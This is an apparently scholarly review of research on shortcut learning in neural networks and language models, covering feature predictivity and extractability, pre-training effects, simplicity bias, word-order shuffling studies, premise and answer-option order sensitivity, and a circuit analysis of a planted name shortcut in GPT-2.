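On another view, how much a shortcut harms generalisation depends only on how well the feature behind it predicts the label in training and how easily a model learns that feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two quantities predictivity and availability. If this is right, shortcuts based on one word, a pair of words or a style would do the same harm whenever both quantities were the same. Context and token order could then affect generalisation only by making a feature easier or harder to learn.

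### Predictivity, availability and description length

A feature's predictivity is easy to calculate. In a task with two labels, it is the share of training examples that the best rule using only that feature classifies correctly. If the labels are equally common and a feature occurs in 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, its predictivity is .9.

Availability is harder to define. Hermann and colleagues use the word for whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than we would expect from the statistics alone. The definition is circular if the only evidence of availability is that the model used the feature, so researchers need a separate measure.

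One such measure is minimum description length (MDL), which Mendelson and Belinkov used to score their probes. To calculate it, Lovering and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who have the same sentences, but only the sender has the labels that mark which ones contain the feature. The sender transmits a first block of labels at one bit each. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain the classifier after each block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so good predictions make the message shorter.

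Suppose there are 1,000 labels. If the classifier needs 100 of them before it gives every correct label a probability of 99%, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If it needs 800, the total is about 803 bits. A low MDL therefore means the classifier learns to detect the feature from few examples. Researchers call such a feature highly extractable.

Lovering and colleagues compare the spurious feature s with the target feature t using the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t). A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. They measure both before the model learns the task, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov probe models after fine-tuning. The two measurements can give opposite results, because a model may come to represent overlap more clearly while relying on it less.

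### One shortcut and four targets

BERT's failure on HANS shows why extractability might matter. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. BERT apparently had the information it needed but relied on word overlap. Lovering and colleagues suspected that overlap was easier to extract.

They first tested this with an LSTM and sequences of ten numbers. The label was 1 if the sequence had the target feature and 0 if it didn't. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. Half of the 200,000 training sequences had both features and half had neither, so either feature alone predicted the label perfectly. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target feature.

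| Target feature | Shortened example | MDL of target (kilobits) | MDL of the 2 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 5 5 11 12 2 | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| Two adjacent numbers are equal | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242.20 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 7 2 11 12 7 | 397.64 | 0.37 |

When the target was a 1, the LSTM stopped making errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training set (200 sequences). It kept making errors when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, even when counterexamples were a large part of the training set.

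The exact MDL values for the three harder targets are less informative than they seem, so the experiment in effect compares one very easy target with three very hard ones. Sending the 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200 kilobits. The last two targets took more than that because the classifiers overfitted the early blocks and then assigned high probability to wrong labels in later ones.

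Only the targets here involve order or position. The shortcut is always a single token, so the results can't show that shortcuts based on order do more harm. If anything, they suggest that an LSTM would be slow to adopt such a shortcut when an easier feature was available. Bastings and colleagues' LSTM scored near-perfectly on the ordered-pair shortcut, which is compatible with this because nothing else in those synthetic examples predicted the label.

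Form and availability also change together in this experiment. The easy target, like the shortcut, is a single token, while the three hard targets are relations between tokens. The results could therefore also mean that LSTMs favour single tokens, whatever their MDL.

The training data are also ambiguous because they never contain the target without a 2. A rule that requires both features therefore fits every example just as well as the intended rule. Some of the LSTMs learned to recognise a hard target when it came with a 2, but not when it appeared alone.

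### Twenty pairs of features in English

In the second experiment, which used a wider range of features, Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences and trained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones. The target feature was whether a sentence obeyed one of three grammar rules. The spurious features included particular words, sentence length, tense and whether a noun was singular. One rule was that "any" and "ever" usually need a negative context, so "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation word but is ungrammatical, because "not" is in the wrong part of the sentence.

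Combining rules and spurious features gave 20 datasets, each with 2,000 training examples to begin with. For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model's F-score exceeded .99. They then calculated how closely this share followed MDL, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

| Model | Ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL of spurious feature alone | MDL of target alone |
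|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −.82 | −.71 | .44 |
| RoBERTa | −.74 | −.73 | .14 |
| T5 | −.67 | −.27 | .48 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −.58 | −.49 | .36 |
| GPT-2 | −.50 | −.45 | −.08 |

The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. When the target was much easier to extract, they learned the right rule without any counterexamples, even though the shortcut would have worked just as well in training.

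For BERT and RoBERTa, the MDL of the spurious feature alone predicted the result almost as well as the ratio did, while the target's MDL alone predicted it poorly. This may mean that the ease of the shortcut matters more than the difficulty of the task. But the targets came from only three rules, so they may not have varied enough for a fair comparison, and the 20 datasets are not 20 independent tests.

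Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task such as parsing, which might make grammatical features easier to extract, and then checking whether the model uses them more.

### How pre-training changes the preference

Changing the amount of pre-training comes close to that test, because it alters the model and leaves the shortcut as it was. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, did this with a dataset called MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set). They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. One linguistic feature was whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Another was whether the sentence contains an adjective. The surface features were:

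- whether the sentence contains "the"
- whether "the" comes before "a"
- whether the first word is "the"
- whether the sentence exceeds a certain length
- whether it is in title case

The first is a single-token shortcut and the second is close to an ordered pair.

Both features predicted the label perfectly in training. In the test sentences they disagreed, and the linguistic feature gave the correct label. Warstadt and colleagues wrote the test sentences from different templates from those used in training, so that a model couldn't score well by recognising a familiar pattern. They scored each model by the Matthews correlation between its answers and the correct labels. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface feature.

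"Learning Which Features Matter" tested 12 RoBERTa models pre-trained for the study on between 1 million and 1 billion words, along with the public RoBERTa-base, pre-trained on about 30 billion. The models with little pre-training could learn the linguistic features when nothing else predicted the label, but when a surface feature also predicted it, they mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic features with some regularity.

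In further tests, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which the surface feature was misleading. Models with more pre-training generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the linguistic rule, and RoBERTa-base needed few or none.

This is a serious problem for any account based on form alone. "The" before "a" is the same ordered pair for every model and predicts the training labels equally well for all of them, yet the models differed in how much they tended to rely on surface features like it. However, the overall result combines all 20 tasks, so it doesn't show whether models rely more on word order or on a single word. RoBERTa-base also had more parameters than some of the other models and was pretrained on a wider range of text, so the number of words may not explain the whole difference.

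Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early and learn much later that these features matter. That seems to leave something for availability to explain, since a model could extract a feature and still not use it. But their control tests show only that a model can learn the feature from thousands of clear examples, not how quickly it learns. MDL might keep falling long after a model can pass such a test. Measuring MDL in each of the 13 models would show whether the change in preference follows the change in extractability.

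### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, adapted Lovering and colleagues' design to this setting. They had GPT-2 continue the opening of a film review. The reward was higher for positive text if the opening contained the target feature, and for negative text otherwise.

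The table's last column gives the share of counterexamples that GPT-2 needed in training to get a high reward on openings with only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening begins with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | "review" follows the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
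| "film" instead of "movie" | Opening begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$" present, after "#" if both occur | "#" present | 1.33 | None |
| "$" present, before "#" if both occur | "#" present | 1.58 | None |
| Opening begins with "-" | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles reversed. When the task was to count spaces, GPT-2 relied on the dash until half of the training set contradicted it. When the dash was the target, GPT-2 used it from the start and ignored the spaces. Each feature was equally reliable in both cases before counterexamples were added, so predictivity can't explain the difference.

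The two rows with "$" and "#" differ only in the order of the symbols. Putting "$" second raised its MDL from 107 to 127, which made the target slightly harder to extract, but not enough to change what GPT-2 learned.

The results were less consistent on openings that had only the target feature. For most of the harder targets, GPT-2 earned low rewards on these even after training on many counterexamples. As in the LSTM experiment, the training data never included the target alone, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned separate responses to the combinations in that data. They also excluded runs in which GPT-2 failed on openings with neither feature. Their evidence comes from small models and artificial prefixes, and it doesn't show how strong the effect is when many features compete.

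### When the less predictive feature wins

In most of these experiments, the two features started out equally predictive. Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately, using vectors of numbers and images, with no text. Each vector combined two hidden values, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature that the model should use:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The factors α_s and α_c control how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s amplifies the shortcut without changing how well it predicts the label.

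Even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues calculated how much more each network relied on it. When both features had a predictivity of .9, the networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, as in one setting where it was amplified 64 times as much and had a predictivity of .85. The bias grew with the number of layers, but networks without a nonlinear step between layers showed little of it.

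They also derived how predictivity and amplification trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let α be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the average distance of its values from zero on the side that matches the label, measured in standard deviations. A predictivity of .9 corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and .85 to about 1.04. Under the approximations in the proof, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. It would therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification exceeded about 1.28/1.04 = 1.23 times that of the other.

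In images, an object's size can have the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds, or removing its colour, made a classifier better at recognising birds against misleading backgrounds.

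Repetition may have a similar role in text, which would fit the large effect of style shortcuts on the Llama models. But a feature's share of a text is harder to measure than its share of an image, and the analogy needs to be tested separately.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer another way to calculate availability. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to a neural network, to split what the network learns into components. The error along each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where λ is the component's eigenvalue, η is the learning rate and t is training time. If one component has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network learns it ten times as fast.

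In their analysis of linear networks, the features with large eigenvalues are those shared by the largest groups of training examples. Availability therefore depends partly on the makeup of the dataset, so it isn't always separate from the statistics that determine predictivity. Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks trained on images, where shortcuts were less predictive but more available than the core features.

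### How the amount of data changes the choice

Researchers call the tendency of neural networks to find simple rules before complex ones simplicity bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will give up a simple shortcut for a more complex rule. Here the message has two parts, the rule itself and whatever the receiver still needs to recover the labels:

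total cost = L + N × c

The theory is that a network learns the rule with the lowest total L + Nc, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and c is the average number of extra bits per label. A rule that predicts the labels well has a low c.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.30 bits per example, and a robust rule takes 700 bits, plus 0.05 bits per example. For a task with two equally common labels, this corresponds to the shortcut being right about 95% of the time and the robust rule more than 99% of the time.

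| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 bits | 725 bits |
| 2,400 | 820 bits | 820 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | 1,200 bits |

The robust rule takes 600 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits on each example, so it makes up the difference after 600/0.25 = 2,400 examples. Anything that makes the rule easier to describe reduces this number. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training does so, because the model already contains some of the structure that the rule needs. If pre-training shortened the robust rule's description from 700 bits to 300, the switch to that rule would come after 800 examples.

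The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of why BERT relied on word overlap. The heuristic covers 2,419 training examples in MNLI and is right on 2,158 of them, or 89%. A model that gave "entailment" a probability of 89% on each would need about 0.49 bits per example to encode the labels, or 1,200 bits in total. A grammatical rule could remove at most those 1,200 bits, so it would shorten the total description only if adding it took fewer. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, the possible reduction became much larger, and BERT stopped relying on overlap. The calculation ignores the other clues in those sentences, but it shows how a model trained on a very large dataset can keep using a shortcut if few examples contradict it.

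Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below or above five, and the digit's colour served as an easy but unreliable clue. They estimated L for each feature by training networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label. They then trained other networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which reliance switched from one feature to the other. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of .976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually.

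More data didn't always help. In another version of the task, each image carried a small watermark that identified the group of images it came from, which helped to predict the label. The many watermarks were hard to learn, so with a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the digits. With more data they switched to the watermarks, which would fail on a new group. A shortcut therefore needn't be simple, and the easiest feature to learn is sometimes the one that generalises.

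These tests used networks trained from scratch on data with a few cleanly separated features. A film review contains dozens of overlapping, partly reliable clues, and Marty and colleagues accept that a network may blend features in such cases instead of switching between them.

### How an easy feature can hold back a harder one

The compression account compares fully learned rules, but a network learns gradually and may never learn the better one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse this learning process for a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, as in Schwartz and Stanovsky's XOR example. The third number is spurious and agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers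 are noise.

At first, the weights for both features grow exponentially, but those for the third number have a large head start and soon dominate. The network then gives confident, correct answers to nearly all the training examples. These examples produce very little error to drive further learning, so the weights for the first two numbers almost stop growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious number agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions, where it disagrees. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the correct rule if the spurious number were absent. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so that exceptions become very rare. In simulations with more exceptions, the network later learned the correct rule but also kept the shortcut, in a separate set of neurons.

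The harder feature here is a combination, and the easier one is a single input. If language models learn in a similar way, a shortcut that depends on context should be at a disadvantage against one that depends on a single word. The pre-training of language models provides some evidence for this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked how well models predicted individual tokens during training. The error on a token typically stayed high, fell fairly quickly and then levelled off.

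For each token, researchers measured how much of the preceding text a model needed to reach 90% of the predictive performance it had with the full context. The models first learned the tokens that needed little context. Average learning time rose steadily with the amount of context needed, including beyond 256 tokens.

This suggests that rules involving distant words are less available than local ones, which matters for the shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted, because their two tokens can be far apart. But Wang and colleagues studied next-token prediction rather than shortcuts in a labelled task. They also found that models learn frequent tokens earlier, which could explain part of the trend if tokens that need long contexts tend to be rare.

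### Does availability explain anything?

A sceptic could object that availability only redescribes what models do, because we call overlap available if a model relies on it and unavailable otherwise. Hermann and colleagues' broad definition is open to this objection, since it covers whatever makes a model use a feature more than the statistics would predict.

Researchers can measure or set availability before seeing which feature the model chooses. Lovering and colleagues calculated MDL from each feature separately, then tested which feature models used when both were present. Their prediction could have failed, for instance if models had always chosen the spurious feature or had needed the same number of counterexamples for every pair. Hermann and colleagues set the amplification themselves, so their vector experiments don't depend on any measurement of the trained network.

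Part of the objection remains. To calculate MDL, Lovering and colleagues trained all of the model's weights to detect a feature. They therefore measured how fast the model learns the feature alone and used this to predict what it learns when another feature is present. That is a real prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model learns one feature faster than the other. The explanation has to come from the properties of the features, such as how often they occur, how much of the input they fill and how much context they require.

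Context and order may therefore be among the causes of availability, which would make the two accounts compatible. Their predictions differ only for shortcuts that have different forms but the same predictivity and MDL. If a model adopted an ordered pair and a single word equally often under those conditions, order would have no effect of its own. None of these studies matched shortcuts in this way. The closest comparison is the pair of "$" and "#" tasks, where the order of the symbols barely affected the MDL and GPT-2 learned the target in both.

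## Do models use context and order, or ignore them?

A shortcut failure can involve order in two ways. The shortcut may use order, as a rule based on "3 out of 10" does, or it may ignore order that the task requires. The same is true of context. For example, a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" is ignoring context that the task requires. Evidence that models ignore order would therefore support the claim that failures involve order in the second sense, but count against it in the first.

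### Four combinations

| | Task can be solved without context or order | Task needs context or order |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut ignores them | "Spielberg" makes a review positive, although words such as "dreadful" show that it is negative | "Not" makes a hypothesis a contradiction, whatever the premise says |
| Shortcut uses them | "7 out of 10" makes a review positive, although the rest of it is plain complaint | "Very good" makes a phrase positive, even in "not very good" |

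Bastings and colleagues worked with sentiment and toxicity datasets, where single words often reveal the label, and planted shortcuts that use context or order. Gardner and colleagues consider nearly the opposite case, in which a single word predicts the label although the task requires combining words. Schwartz and Stanovsky's example, "very good", is a shortcut that uses some context in a task that needs more. Eisenstein worries most about words such as "pizza", which are irrelevant in any context, and Joshi and colleagues distinguish such words from "not".

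If poor generalisation depends on how easily features are learned, models should usually generalise worst when the shortcut ignores order but the task requires it, because the shortcut is then much easier to learn than the target. Lovering and colleagues' number sequences had this form whenever the target was a relation between two numbers. Zhou and colleagues' style shortcuts fit the table less well, since they depend on many words but hardly on their order.

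### Shuffled sentences

Several researchers have scrambled word order to test whether models need it. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three BERT-family models on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, half from each class, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example.

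Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, also shuffled one text per example, and reshuffled it until no two neighbouring words were still together. They counted all of RoBERTa's predictions, right or wrong. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis of NLI pairs, making 100 versions of each pair in which no word kept its original place. Their figures below are for RoBERTa-large, on pairs it had labelled correctly before the shuffling.

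| Task | What the model decides | Predictions unchanged, Pham and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | – | – |
| RTE | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7% | – | – |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 83.2% | 88.4% | – |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 80.4% | – |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 84.0% | 84.8% | – |
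| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | – | – |
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction? | – | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| SNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction? | – | 81.1% | 76.0% |

The models' performance fell to chance only on CoLA, so they can detect scrambled word order when the task is about grammar. On the other tasks, they mostly gave the same answers after the words were scrambled. Sorting the words alphabetically did no more damage than shuffling them randomly. When Gupta and colleagues sorted the words of each MNLI hypothesis alphabetically, RoBERTa kept 79.1% of its predictions, with an average confidence of about 95%.

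Some of these percentages understate how much the models depend on word order. A shuffled hypothesis isn't entailed by anything, so "not entailment" is a sensible answer, and half of the RTE examples already had that label. If a model kept all of those answers, it would need to keep only 51.4% of its "entailment" answers to reach 75.7% overall. The same calculation gives at least 66% for QQP and 79% for QNLI. It doesn't apply to SST-2, where neither label amounts to a rejection.

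The best-known figure from Sinha and colleagues is that for 98.7% of MNLI pairs, at least one of the 100 shuffled versions received the correct label. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. The average of 70.7% is more informative. A model that looked only at which words occur would have scored 100%, and the older recurrent model InferSent came closer, at 84.2%.

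Two NLI experts did much worse than RoBERTa on shuffled pairs, with accuracies of 58% and 38%. The comparison is unfair to the experts, because Sinha and colleagues gave them only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly.

### What the models used instead

Pham and colleagues looked for the cues that remain after shuffling. For sentiment, they took the reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffled versions and used LIME to find the most important word in each. When a dictionary listed that word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that the most important word alone is enough to classify at least 60% of their SST-2 examples.

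For QNLI, they found 15 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) in RoBERTa that match similar words in the question and the passage. Switching off these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5% on examples the model had got right, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. Chance was 50%, so the word-matching heads accounted for about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

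These cues also remain after changes that reverse the meaning. Pham and colleagues changed a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions to one about how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions. RoBERTa still predicted with 99% confidence that the passage answered it.

Models can learn to treat scrambled text differently with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from ones with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it as usual. Its sensitivity to shuffling rose by 50% to almost 100%, but average accuracy on ordinary examples changed by at most about one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled sentence pairs. The share of pairs for which the model labelled at least one shuffled version correctly fell from 98% to 33%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed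 at about 91%.

These results suggest that the benchmarks rarely require information from word order that can't be inferred from the words alone. A model that gives the same answer after a film review is shuffled may be using a shortcut, but it may also be responding to "thrilling", which is good evidence of a positive opinion in any order. The shuffling studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't establish which of the original examples required word order.

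### Order that survives the shuffling

The strongest claim that word order matters little came from a study of pre-training. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) describes RoBERTa models pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words. After fine-tuning on normal text, they did nearly as well on GLUE as a model pre-trained on normal sentences. The paper attributes most of the success of masked language modeling to statistics about which words occur together.

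Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* and reached a different conclusion. Shuffling lowered the average GLUE score by 3.3 points, but removing position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in a Transformer, lowered it by 18.6. These embeddings would be of little use if the shuffled text contained no information about order.

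Ravishankar and colleagues found that some information about word order remained after shuffling. The original researchers had shuffled whole words before splitting them into smaller pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in order. In short sentences, some words also stay next to their original neighbours by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the individual pieces, a weak signal remained, because sentences of different lengths tend to contain different words.

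They also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's representations which of two words came first in an unshuffled sentence. It was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position embeddings. This result is less informative because the classifier worked on representations of unshuffled sentences. It shows that the shuffled model encodes position, but not how much it learned about English word order.

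Their results on harder tasks are better evidence that order matters:

| Task | Normal pre-training | Shuffled words | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| ReCoRD (filling gaps in news summaries) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs to know who explained the theory to tell who "he" is. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were also filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues, and the shuffled model did especially badly on both. All the models could have learned normal word order during fine-tuning, so the remaining gap suggests that fine-tuning alone wasn't enough.

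### The chef and the onion

Averages can also hide a model's use of word order in a few examples. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) point out in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* that the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" already suggest who chopped what. Order is decisive only in an unusual sentence such as "The onion chopped the chef".

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell whether a noun was a subject or an object from BERT's representation of it. On typical sentences, the classifier did well at every layer, even before BERT had processed any context. On sentences with nouns in unexpected roles, it was wrong in the early layers and became accurate only in the later ones. When they swapped the subject and object of the same sentence, the classifier was accurate on both versions in the higher layers. Both versions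 contain the same words, so the difference in a noun's representation between them must come from word order.

The researchers trained and tested new classifiers on scrambled sentences. Even though no word had moved more than two places, the classifiers did little better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles.

This is good evidence that BERT represents order when order matters, and GPT-2 gave similar results. But the evidence doesn't show that a fine-tuned classifier uses this information. BERT failed on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, perhaps because fine-tuning on MNLI had taught it to rely on word overlap rather than order.

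Recent models also seem able to do without word order in some settings. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tests whether models can extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem from a chain of reasoning whose words have been shuffled. The models reached 62% to 90% accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the original ones. Shuffling pieces of words instead of whole words reduced accuracy to 1% for one model and 3% for another. But finding an answer in finished reasoning is easier than producing the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the models could solve the problems without order.

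### When models use order in the wrong way

A model can also rely on word order and still be wrong. The subsequence and constituent rules that HANS tests both depend on word order, but HANS couldn't show whether BERT had learned them or just the overlap rule.

Gupta and colleagues replaced each hypothesis with the words of its own premise in alphabetical order, which kept the full word overlap but hardly any of the original word sequences. RoBERTa still answered "entailment" for 90.5% of these pairs in MNLI and 81.3% in SNLI, so overlap alone was usually enough to produce that answer. Keeping the original sequences may strengthen the effect, but we can't test this with an unsorted copy of the premise, because every sentence entails itself and "entailment" would be the correct answer.

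Researchers studying order in large language models have mainly tested changes that shouldn't affect the answer. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues found performance drops of over 30% when premises were not in the order the reasoning uses them. But *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in a majority of the models tested, an effect also known in people.

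Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found much less sensitivity to premise order in GPT models. Their prompts describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people with premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the premises changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11.2 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

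This is consistent with the older result. Jiang and Zhai started with premises in random order, so they compared one random order with another, not with the order of the reasoning. They also acknowledge that their questions allow a shortcut. Amy, who is at the front of the line, appears in only one premise, always as the person in front. A model can answer from that premise alone, wherever it appears in the prompt.

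The loss from rewriting the premises is more relevant to ordered pairs. A rule that the first person named is in front works for every original premise but fails for the rewritten ones. Some of the models' errors may come from using this rule, although "behind" could also be harder for them to process.

Reasoning removed most of the inconsistency. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 79.2% of the matched prompts. With high reasoning effort, this share rose to 99.4%, and accuracy was above 99% on both versions. In a separate test with 2,048 people, accuracy was 94% on the original prompts and 65% on the rewritten ones, but that test also presented the problems differently, so length may not be the cause of the drop.

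### The order of answer options

Current models are more sensitive to the order of options in multiple-choice questions. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options and counted a question as unstable if the model's choice changed in any rotation. They used MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These are the results when the models answered without being told to reason first:

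| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU unstable | ARC accuracy | ARC unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

In all eight cases, the share of unstable questions is somewhat higher than the error rate. A plausible explanation is that position mostly determines the answer when the model can't work out the correct one. Hanna and Feng's averages can't confirm this because they don't show whether the unstable questions are the ones that are hard for the models.

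A model's answers can be unstable without the model following a rule such as "choose the first option". Hanna and Feng tested for such a preference by measuring how much accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, telling the model to reason first reduced this variation from 5.6 points to 0.8, but 53.3% of the questions remained unstable. The model's answers still depended on the order, but no longer favoured any position much overall. Reasoning reduced the share of unstable questions by 7.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini, but the share was slightly higher with reasoning for Qwen2.5-7B.

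A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that process both text and images, allows for this with the difference

Δ = flip rate with a new order − flip rate with the same order.

Only the part of the instability that exceeds ordinary variation then counts as an effect of order.

How much order matters depends heavily on the task. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) examines prompts that contain many instances and varies where those with the majority label appear. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was at least 40 points for every model, and about 90 for Llama 4 Maverick. These gaps compare extremes, so they don't estimate the loss from a random reordering. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a small set contains a given item, and finds that reordering the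 set made answers inconsistent for only a few percent of queries.

These tests show that the order of premises or options can change an answer, but none of them traces the effect to a correlation in the training data. The cause could be a learned shortcut or some difficulty with processing long inputs. The tests also concern the order of whole statements, while the older shuffling tests concern the order of words within a sentence. A model could be too sensitive to statement order and still not be sensitive enough to word order, or the reverse.

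### How GPT-2 processes an actor's name

The shortcut seen most clearly inside a model is one that ignores context. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens also traced how GPT-2 processed the actors' names they planted in film reviews. When the names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average.

To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers ran it on a review with the name linked to negative reviews and on the same review with a neutral name. They then copied the output of one component from the second run into the first and measured the change in the difference between the two labels' scores. Head 11.2, an attention head in the last layer, had the largest effect, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6 in the layer before. Head 11.2 gave more attention to the planted name than to neutral names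 and pushed the model's output towards the label linked to the planted name.

These heads depended mainly on the first layer's MLP, a component that processes each token's vector separately. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the early layers retrieve information about the name and the later heads carry it to the point where the model gives its answer. To test this, they copied only this pathway's activations from reviews with the planted name into reviews with neutral names. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the name itself was present, so the pathway explained a little over half of the name's effect on these reviews. It explained 69% of the effect on negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy.

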